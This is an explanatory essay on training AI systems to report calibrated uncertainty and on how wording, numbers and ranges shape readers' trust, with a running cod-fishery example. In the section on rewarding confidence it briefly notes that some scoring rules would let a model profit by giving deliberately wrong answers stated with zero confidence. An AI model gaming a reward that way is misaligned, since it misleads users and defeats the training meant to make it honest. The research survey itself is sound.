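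Answering only when confidence exceeds a target is a good rule for facts such as birthdays, but it works poorly for chance events. Suppose an AI system knows that a cod stock has a 30% chance of falling below its limit. The answer "it won't" is then 70% likely to be right, so the system should say "it won't" if the target is 50% and "I don't know" if the target is 75%. Neither answer tells the fishery manager that the risk is 30%. Kalai and colleagues concede that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, but defend using all three as a practical improvement on using only correct and incorrect.

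### Rewarding honest confidence

Proper scoring rules avoid this problem because they score the probability itself. If a model's reward is one minus the Brier score, its average reward is highest when it reports the true chance. For the cod stock, where the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% gets an average reward of 0.79, while a forecast of 0% gets 0.70.

When a model has to supply an answer as well as a confidence, calibration alone is not enough. A model could give answers it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence in them, and be perfectly calibrated. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combined the two aims. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let g be the model's stated confidence. The reward is

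c − (g − c)².

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model honestly states g = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. The logarithmic score would remove this incentive, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

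Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that each depended on two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they left out one or both paragraphs. They measured the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers. The error was 0.37 after ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, and 0.03 after training with the combined reward. Accuracy was about the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%.

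The gain carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 40 percentage points before any training, 46 after ordinary training and 21 with the combined reward.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, also trained a model to state its confidence after answering factual questions. Their reward is 2g − g² for a correct answer and −g² for a wrong one, where g is the stated confidence. This is algebraically the same as Damani and colleagues' reward. The calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence helped much less in a related comparison.

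In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure. A correct answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%. After training, 59% of the model's wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38%.

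These signals are useful when the missing information exists somewhere. When low stated confidence triggered a search for documents, the trained model answered 41.6% of questions exactly right, compared with 28.4% for a system that searched every time. But the tests used only factual questions. If a model's confidence is low because an event depends on chance, a search won't reveal the outcome.

### Training on forecasts that have resolved

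Forecasting questions involve chance, and prediction markets and news archives supply thousands of them with known outcomes. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics, science and sport. The model saw only information from before a cutoff date, and the questions resolved 7 to 90 days later.

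Repeating the training with five different proper scoring rules as the reward produced models with different calibration, although in theory each rule makes the true probability the best report. On 965 new questions, the calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the logarithmic score and to 0.057 with the Brier score, but only to 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The new questions came from the same source as the old ones, so the results provide little evidence about other subjects.

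In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B on 2,113 resolved questions, mostly about politics and finance, from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, the model could search the web up to three times, read pages and fetch economic data, while filters removed anything published after the cutoff. The reward was one minus the Brier score.

On 265 later questions, the calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The trained model's Brier score was 0.254, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Both did slightly worse than a forecaster who always says 50%, who would score 0.25. The market's prices, which the models could not see, scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only those that the market had priced between 10% and 90%. They tested the model only on Polymarket questions, so the study does not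 show whether the better calibration extends to fish or epidemics.

The training also discouraged abstaining, since giving no forecast scored 0.55 and forecasting 50% scored 0.75 regardless of the outcome. The model went from forecasting on 79% of questions to nearly 100%, so the calibration errors before and after training cover somewhat different sets of questions.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report better evidence of transfer. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events and had it forecast most events on several dates as news came in, which gave 3,965 training examples. They scored all the forecasts for an event against the same outcome. On new questions from the same collection, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. On FutureX, a separate benchmark, it fell from 0.612 to 0.528. Many of these questions have more than two possible outcomes, so the scores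 run higher than on yes-or-no questions. FutureX also consists of questions about current events, so this is transfer to a neighbouring field at most.

### One outcome is a poor teacher

A proper scoring rule gives the true probability the best score on average, but a worse forecast can score better on a single outcome. If the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 10% scores better than the correct forecast seven times in ten. It takes about 84 such events for the correct forecast's expected lead to reach twice the typical variation from chance.

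Forecasting the same event on several dates does not solve this. If an unlikely outcome occurs, it rewards the wrong forecasts on every date.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) tested how random outcomes affect training, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model received higher rewards the closer it came to the right answer. Other copies were trained the same way, but with each right answer randomly replaced by 0 or 100. An answer of 30, for example, had a 30% chance of becoming 100 and otherwise became 0. Another copy was rewarded only for correct formatting. After 512 problems, the copy trained on the right answers got about 75% right, and the copy rewarded only for formatting got about 67.5%. The copies trained on random outcomes averaged about 65%, so those outcomes had taught them nothing useful.

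In a separate experiment on real questions that had already resolved, Levy's models ended up answering 50% every time, which is the safe answer for a model that has learned nothing else.

A flaw in the training method probably caused part of the trouble, as Levy acknowledged in a note added in October 2026. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model forecast the same event several times and compares each reward with the group's average. The standard version also divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards, which depends on the outcome. For forecasts close to 30%, Brier rewards vary more than twice as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread therefore reduces how much the model learns from the rarer outcome.

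Ye and colleagues derive the probability that such training actually aims for. If q is the true chance, σ₁ the spread when the event happens and σ₀ the spread when it doesn't, the target is approximately

(q/σ₁)/(q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀).

For a model that already gives the correct 30%, with little variation between its forecasts, this comes to about 16%. Once the model says 16%, the target moves to about 8%, so training pushes the forecast towards certainty. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found this overconfidence in experiments, and also found that two other training methods without the division gave well-calibrated models. Turtel and colleagues left the division out of GRPO, which fixes the problem there too. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the flaw worsened the probabilities but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right, so a developer who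 tracked only accuracy would probably miss it.

Because outcomes are noisy, Levy trained models to predict market prices instead. This worked well, and small models came closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But a model trained this way learns to imitate the market, including its mistakes. The method also requires an active market on the system's future, which few complex systems have (there is little trading on the future of cod stocks, for example).

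### Outcomes that arrive too late

The fishery manager's question about 2031 will not produce a reward until 2031. Old five-year forecasts can't substitute, because a current model has probably read how they turned out. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn of this kind of leak. The studies above avoided it in different ways. Afifi and colleagues and Ye and colleagues used only events from after the model's release, which limits a training question's time horizon to the model's age. For Ye and colleagues, that was seven months, from the model's release in July 2025 to the end of their training forecasts in February 2026. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on questions while they are still open, which prevents leaks but still requires waiting for the answers.

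Training a model on questions about the next 90 days doesn't teach it how much changes in five years, by which time fish have bred, ministers have changed and capelin may have disappeared and come back. Some of the skill might still carry over to longer-term questions, such as the habit of starting from how often similar events occur.

Simulation addresses both the noise and the delay in feedback from real outcomes. A computer can run a fishery forward five years in seconds and repeat the run a thousand times, as Lee and colleagues did with games and epidemics. The reward can then compare the forecast with the true chance, so if that chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% always scores better than one of 10%. Developers can also simulate as many rare collapses as training requires. Lee and colleagues suggest such training as future work. They found that models underestimated both simulated growth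 and real measles outbreaks, which gives some reason to hope that a correction learned in simulation would help in reality.

The weakness is that the model would learn the simulator's probabilities, which may differ from those of the real system. A model trained on a strategy game in which most quantities grow might predict growth in a fish stock that is about to collapse. Developers could reduce this risk by training on many simulators with different rules, without identifying which one is running. The model would then have to account for both chance and its ignorance of the rules. It still could not learn about a mechanism that no programmer had thought to include, so developers would need to test it on forecasts of real systems before using it to answer the manager's question.

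### Models that are rarely wrong

Calibration training needs wrong answers as well as right ones, and the best models now make few mistakes on many of the available questions. If a model gets everything right in training, it can learn to state 100% confidence every time, and will then do the same on questions it can't answer.

In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) dealt with this by damaging a copy of the model. In one version they randomly switched off parts of the network, and in another they trained the copy to lose some of its knowledge. The damaged copy then made mistakes on easy science and common-sense questions. The researchers used these mistakes to train a probe, a small program that uses the model's internal activity to estimate the chance that its answer is right. They then attached the probe to the undamaged model, which left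 the model's answers unchanged.

A probe trained on the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.551 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Training the probe on a copy of the model with parts switched off reduced the error to 0.179. This method improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 comparisons across three models and two hard tests. The gain carried over to mathematics problems without multiple-choice options, where the calibration error fell from 0.523 to 0.184.

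Most of the improvement came from lower confidence overall. In half of the comparisons, the new probes separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Their confidence was sometimes too low on easy questions. For Llama, the error on a grade-school science test rose from 0.054 to 0.199. The other method, which made the copy lose knowledge, helped less on hard questions but did less harm on easy ones.

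In a side experiment, Hager and colleagues trained probes to recognise ambiguous questions, to see whether such questions could stand in for ones the model can't answer correctly. The results were unreliable, and the probes often got worse at picking out wrong answers. The internal signs of ambiguity and of missing knowledge seem to differ, at least in these models. Ambiguity differs from chance in a fish stock, but the result suggests that developers should not expect a model trained on one kind of uncertainty to recognise another.

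### One number for two messages

A model should abstain when it has no basis for a probability, but when the probability is well understood, it should state it firmly, even if it is 50%. None of the rewards above trains a model to make this distinction. Kalai and colleagues' scheme encourages a model to abstain on a fair coin toss, and Afifi and colleagues' encourages it to give a number when it has no basis for one.

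A single confidence figure can't show whether uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance. One model may report 30% based on information about this particular stock, and another based only on the fact that 30% of all stocks fall below their limits. Both have the same expected reward on this stock, so training does not reward either for reporting the difference. Damani and colleagues note that their method does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Guo and colleagues use the terms, but they define an "aleatoric" error as a wrong answer given with 50% confidence or less. On a factual question, such an error still reflects ignorance, although the confidence figure is more honest.

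*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) links made-up answers to ignorance, not chance. A filter that blocks every low-confidence answer would therefore also block a sound 30% forecast. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes training a model to report a distribution over several answers. This is better when several answers are possible, but an even split could still reflect either chance, as with a fair coin, or ignorance.

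A model could distinguish chance from ignorance by also reporting how much particular new evidence would change its forecast. Developers could train this by asking the model for a forecast and an expected revision, then showing it the evidence and comparing the expected revision with the actual one. Ye and colleagues' forecasts on successive dates would be a natural source of examples. The reward would still have to score the forecasts themselves, because otherwise the model could do well by never revising them.

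Developers' written rules are more general than this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, in October 2026. The spec now follows five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and omits much of the earlier, more detailed guidance on style. The first version, from May 2024, ranked possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That ranking works for facts such as birthdays, but it can't be applied to a forecast of 30%, because a single outcome can't make the forecast right or wrong. A broad duty to be calibrated covers such a forecast, but developers still have to work out how a model should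 show whether its 30% comes from knowing the odds or from knowing very little.

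## Words, numbers and ranges for uncertainty

A reader's belief may depend on how a forecast is expressed, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. For example, a language model can describe a 30% risk as "unlikely", "a real possibility", "30%", "three in ten" or "between 20% and 40%".

### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

Words are probably the most natural format, but they are vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also think "possible" means a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two are equally common. A fishery manager who dreads a collapse might therefore take the word to mean a higher probability than the AI system estimated.

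Some organisations have tried to define probability words numerically. The Actuary's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes a scale that the analyst Sherman Kent wrote for the CIA in 1964. "Probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. The scale has no phrase for a risk of 15%, which falls between these two ranges.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses seven terms for probability, from "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%) to "virtually certain" (above 99%). In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability that the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could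 also open the panel's table of definitions. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term. The table shows the median answers, with the first two groups combined under "words alone".

| Term | Panel's definition | Words alone | Words with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

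Without numbers in the text, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability, about one in three. The median for "very likely" was closer to the definition, but a quarter of readers put it below 70%. Readers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities each term could cover, and for "likely" these were typically 30 percentage points apart.

Access to the definitions hardly helped. For "very unlikely", 7.5% of the readers who could open the table of definitions gave a range entirely within the panel's, compared with 4.6% of those who couldn't.

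Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, but the median estimate for "very unlikely" was still 17%, even though the text beside it gave a figure below 10%. Double negatives may partly explain this. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained one, such as a claim that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. The researchers averaged each reader's answers over three sentences, so someone who answered 5% twice, then lost track of the negatives and answered 95%, would have an average of 35%. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so this is probably not the main reason.

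The same pattern appears in other countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing numbers beside the words reduced the error and made the estimates more similar across languages.

This matters most for rare events. The government estimates a 3% chance that northern cod will be below their limit in 2029, which is "very unlikely" on the panel's scale. The median reader in the 2009 experiment would have taken that phrase to mean a risk eleven times as high.

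Another option is to change the definitions to suit the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, based new ranges on how Americans said they used the terms. According to Budescu, about 40% of British and Australian readers' estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the panel's. Most estimates still fell outside the new ranges, and part of the gain came simply from widening the ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely", which also makes those terms less informative.

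Words also direct readers' attention towards or away from an outcome. Teigen (2025) recalls asking people about two forecasters, one of whom had used a positive phrase about the oil price reaching a certain level. When told that the price had reached it, two-thirds thought this forecaster was more right, even though the positive phrase conveyed the lower probability. In later experiments, Teigen and a colleague asked people to complete sentences. "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because …" led to reasons for a rise, such as greater demand, while "It is not quite certain …" led to reasons against one. An AI system that calls a cod collapse "possible" may therefore lead the manager to think about how it could happen, and one that calls it "not certain" about how the stock could avoid it, even if both phrases mean 30%.

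### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC uses separate scales for confidence in a finding and the likelihood of an outcome. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors to rate their confidence from "very low" to "very high", depending on how good the evidence is and how far scientists agree. As the IPCC explained in its Fourth Assessment Report, someone can have high confidence that rolling a double six is extremely unlikely, and also that a coin is about as likely as not to land heads.

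With separate scales for probability and confidence, a forecaster can give a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias the same 50% chance of heads, but report high confidence only for the fair coin. Confidence is a rough verbal measure of resilience, although readers can't tell from it what new evidence would change the forecast.

The IPCC's two scales were easier to confuse in its Fourth Assessment Report, because both consisted of probabilities. That report defined "very high confidence" as at least a 9 out of 10 chance of being correct. The *Technical Summary* of the Fifth Assessment Report instead describes confidence as qualitative.

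The 2010 guidance also recommends different formats for different amounts of knowledge. If scientists barely understand a quantity, they should explain what governs it and give neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. If they know only the direction of a change, they can state it and add a confidence level where possible. They should give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and then they needn't state that confidence. Under these rules, an AI system could give a likelihood for northern cod in 2029 if it had good reason to trust the government's model that far. For 2031, it might only be able to explain the roles of capelin, catches and young fish.

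In practice, the panel also writes "very unlikely (medium confidence)". This could mean that the risk is below 10%, based on middling evidence, or that the risk may well be above 10% because the evidence is middling.

In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked scientists who had worked on IPCC reports what probability ranges were implied by combinations of a likelihood term and a confidence level. Their ranges were about 3 percentage points wider and closer to 50% when confidence was "medium" rather than "high". For "likely", 50% of the ranges were within the official definition when confidence was high, but only 18% when it was medium. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%. If the IPCC's own contributors disagree this much, other readers are unlikely to recover the intended meaning.

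Moving towards 50% is reasonable if the stated likelihood ignores weaknesses in the evidence. If the likelihood already accounts for them, the reader discounts the forecast twice. Kause and colleagues cite interviews in which some IPCC authors treated the likelihood and confidence scales as interchangeable, while others considered confidence a separate judgement about the quality of the likelihood. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) adds that some likelihoods come from statistics based on frequencies and others from statistics based on degrees of belief, so neither interpretation fits them all.

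An AI system that gives both a probability and a confidence level should say whether the probability already allows for any weakness in the evidence. For example, it could write "about 30%, after allowing for the model's poor record when capelin are scarce".

### What language models mean by "probably"

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) reports that seven of ten language models translated uncertainty phrases into probabilities much as people do. But whether the statement was true affected the models' answers far more than people's. When an AI system converts an expert's "unlikely" into a percentage, the figure may therefore partly reflect what the model has learned about the subject, not only what the expert meant.

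When a model writes its own hedges, it might use "probably" differently from people and still be informative, as long as it always used the word at the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 sets of questions. To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, they asked the same question several more times and calculated

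confidence = 1 − (share of new answers that contradict the sentence).

They then averaged this over all the model's sentences containing a given phrase. A phrase's average was typically off by 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same set, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points on questions from other sets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 11 points to 26. A user who has learned how much to rely on GPT-5's "probably" in one subject can't assume it means the same in another.

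The models seemed to rank their phrases fairly consistently. For most of them, the correlation between sets of questions was at least 0.68. But much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For most of the models, the choice between one hedge and another therefore conveyed little.

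Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a sensible measure of confidence for questions of fact, but it can fail for chance events. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 30% risk that a cod stock will fall below its limit, and answers "it won't fall below its limit" every time. Because the answers all agree, this method would assign 100% confidence to a statement that has only a 70% chance of being true.

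Hedges can also be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Ulmer and colleagues analysed five commercial models and found that the link between strengthening or weakening phrases and correct answers ranged from perfect to the opposite of what it should be. It is safer for an AI system to work out a number first, take the matching word from a published table, and give the reader both.

### "70% sure" and "a 70% chance"

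In 2011, Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) quotes him as calling it "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was either there or not, so this uncertainty came from missing knowledge, but the same phrase could describe the toss of a slightly biased coin, where the uncertainty comes from chance.

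People often choose their words to fit the kind of uncertainty. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) examined 965 statements from two years of the *New York Times*. Some used "sure", "confident" or "certain", and the rest used likelihood words such as "chance", "likely" or "probability". Likelihood words appeared in 71% of statements about the future and about 45% of those about the past or present. They also appeared in 94% of predictions based on calculation or logic, compared with 51% of those based on intuition or no stated source.

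Listeners also notice the difference between "sure" and "chance". In one experiment, students compared a speaker who was "70% sure" of winning a poker tournament with one who thought there was "a 70% chance". They tended to think the first speaker had his own skill in mind and the second the skill of all the players. Over ten such questions, they gave the predicted answer 7.8 times on average, compared with 5 expected from guessing.

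Another experiment tested whether wording affects how people estimate a probability. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students whether a hypothetical friend, Tom, had worn a cap the day before. The students were told that they had either a vague sense or a clearer impression of seeing the cap, and that Tom wore one either a few times a week or almost every day. About half completed "I am __% sure", and the others "I'd say there is a __% chance". Average estimates were similar, but the "sure" group relied more on the memory and the "chance" group more on Tom's habits. Developers who want a language model to start from how often similar events occur could test whether asking it for "the chance" has the same effect.

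However, the wording of a forecast is a weak signal of the reasoning behind it. In *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) asked 192 people to rate eight versions of an 80% forecast of rain. Some versions used "sure" or "certain" and others "chance" or "probability". Half began in the first person ("I am" or "I think") and half were impersonal ("it is" or "there is"). One four-point scale ran from reasoning about today's signs to reasoning about how often such signs come before rain. Replacing "sure" or "certain" with "chance" or "probability" moved these ratings by only 0.13 points, and the opening had no clear effect. On another four-point scale, for how objective the forecast sounded, the impersonal versions scored 0.99 points higher.

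Changing "I am 70% sure" to "there is a 70% chance" makes a forecast sound much more objective, but only slightly more like a statement about chance. If a language model has guessed the 70%, the second phrase makes the guess sound like a calculation. Løhre and Teigen (2020), in *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, report that people accept "it is uncertain" more readily than "I am uncertain". Training a model on users' approval might therefore favour impersonal wording even where it is misleading.

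People also tend to use "sure" for higher probabilities than "chance". When 154 students chose the more natural wording for various events and filled in the number, they averaged 75% with "sure" and 53% with "chance". "I am 30% sure that the stock will collapse" sounds odd, so a model that knows little about a low risk has no natural short phrase for it.

People can give more extreme probabilities when a subject seems knowable than when it seems random. *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty* reports that people's probabilities were on average 28 points away from 50% for questions about geography, but only 10 points away for football results. People may simply know more about geography. In an experiment that used the same task for everyone, the average was 20 points when people were encouraged to think of the task as knowable and 17 when they were encouraged to think of it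 as random. The effect is small, but an AI system that presents a fishery's future as knowable might make users slightly overconfident in their own predictions.

An AI system should choose a phrase that fits the kind of uncertainty and explain its source, because few readers will infer the source from "sure" or "chance" alone. For chance, it might write: "There is about a 30% chance, mainly because the survival of young fish varies so much. Another survey would hardly change this." For a gap in its knowledge, it might write: "I am about 80% sure that Canada has lowered the limit for this stock. The latest assessment would settle it."

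Many forecasts involve both kinds of uncertainty. Fox and Ülkümen give the example "I'm pretty sure there is a high probability of rain today", which expresses some doubt about the probability itself. The system could likewise say it is fairly confident that the chance is close to 30%. This resembles the climate panel's two scales, but in ordinary English.

### Percentages, frequencies, ranges and charts

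A percentage avoids the vagueness of words, but it can suggest more precision than the forecaster has. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat multiples of 5 as round numbers, so "30%" sounds approximate while "31%" sounds exact. They also cite studies in which people tended to prefer words when speaking and numbers when listening, though this varied with the subject. An AI system that expresses uncertainty in words, as speakers often do, may therefore not give readers the numbers they want.

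A frequency such as "three in ten" could refer to cod stocks of similar size, all fish stocks, or runs of a computer model. An AI system that names the group makes the basis of its forecast easier to check. Northern cod have no close equivalents, so any choice of group will be debatable. Frequencies also suggest chance even when the uncertainty comes from ignorance, which was a drawback of the panel's old definition of confidence as "9 out of 10".

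A range can describe either a probability or an outcome. "A 20% to 40% chance" expresses doubt about the probability, while "between one and six times the limit" describes where the stock may end up. A range of probabilities can also show how much models disagree, which their average does not. The two cod models behind a 30% forecast might give 10% and 50%, or 25% and 35%.

Readers respond to the width of a range. In the 2009 experiment, some readers saw the panel's full range beside "very likely", while others saw a range only 5 points wide. The first group typically gave ranges 23 points wide in return, and the second gave ranges 11 points wide. Budescu and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the width to the evidence, so that one finding might be "likely (66%–85%)" and another "likely (80%–90%)". A range of outcomes also needs a stated probability that the outcome will fall within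 it.

A chart can show which values within a range are more likely. When authors know the whole distribution, the 2010 guidance asks them to draw it or give several percentiles, and to include the extremes as far as possible. A plain bar between two endpoints lacks this information, so a reader may think that all values inside it are equally likely and that those outside are impossible. (A fan chart, which shades the range for each future year, also shows how the uncertainty grows.)

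### One forecast in four formats

The government's forecast for northern cod in 2029, assuming that catches stay at the 2025 level, could appear in any of these forms:

| Format | Forecast | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "The stock is very unlikely to be below its limit in 2029." | The size of the risk, which many readers would put far above 3% |
| Percentage | "There is a 3% chance that the stock will be below its limit in 2029." | How far above or below the limit it might be, and how reliable the 3% is |
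| Frequency | "In about 3 out of 100 cases like this one, the stock would be below its limit in 2029." | The same, and also what counts as a case like this one |
| Range | "The stock will be between 0.98 and 6.25 times its limit in 2029, with 95% probability." | The chance of falling below the limit, and which values in the range are most likely |

An AI system could combine the first two versions by writing "very unlikely (about 3%)", and add the range for a manager who also wants to know how large the stock might become. None of the four versions includes the assumption that capelin stay at their recent average, so the system would have to state it in a separate sentence.

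## How readers respond to confident, hedged and open-ended answers

Suppose an AI system tells the fishery manager that northern cod are very unlikely (about 3%) to be below their limit in 2029. It adds that the figure assumes an average supply of capelin, and that nobody can say how many capelin there will be. This caveat is true and relevant, but it might lead the manager to ignore the 3%. It might also make the system seem more trustworthy. Several experiments suggest how readers react to answers like this, though few of them used forecasts.

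### Trust and appropriate reliance

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about how to act. The two can diverge. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, partly because they feared looking incompetent in front of an expert.

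*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes reliance as appropriate when people accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and a reader accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong ones. The reader accepts 63 right answers and 27 wrong ones. If the system hedges everything and the reader accepts only 70% of each, the reader accepts 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, which is 6 fewer mistakes but also 14 fewer right answers. If the system hedges mostly when it is wrong, the reader might accept 63 right answers and only 10 wrong ones.

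The reader accepts about 70 answers with either kind of hedging, so a survey that measured only overall trust could hardly distinguish the two kinds. The same paper summarises earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

### The calibration gap

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well readers can judge a model's answers. They define the calibration gap as the difference between a reader's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own. In their example, a model gives its answer a probability of 46%, but a reader who sees its explanation thinks the answer is 95% likely to be right.

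The study had 301 American participants, who each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini to multiple-choice exam questions or trivia. Participants could see the model's explanation but not its internal probability. In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations and greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75–78% of the time, but readers' confidence was higher for it only 59–60% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. With GPT-3.5, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better calibrated than other readers.

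The choice of questions may exaggerate readers' overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. Readers used to better performance would look overconfident on these questions even if their expectations were sensible for everyday use. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why readers were so bad at spotting wrong answers.

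In the second experiment, another 179 people read answers that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The answers had a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident when the model sounded surer. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An honest forecast about a complex system has to explain its assumptions, and the extra length may make the forecast seem more reliable than it is.

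Steyvers and colleagues simulated the effect of matching the phrase to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the judgements in which the two happened to match, rather than testing new participants. In those judgements, the calibration gap was narrower for all three models, and readers were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Judging the models better did not help participants answer the exam questions themselves. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They had no other source to consult, whereas a fishery manager who learns that a system is unsure can ask a scientist or set a lower catch.

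Closing the gap also helps only to the extent that the model's confidence is well calibrated. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident on the exam questions, so a reader who matched their confidence exactly would have been overconfident too.

### When the AI always has an answer

AI advice seems to make readers much less willing to say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI model, which the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

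In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. Across the experiments, when people weren't rewarded for accuracy, they got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. In the experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

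Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice on request (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
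| On request, with reminders of the payment (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI advice always shown (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment improved accuracy among people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points. Where advice was optional, payment also led them to ask for it less often. They still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. In the experiment with reminders, the payment rule implies that people with AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, and people without AI lost about 3 cents.

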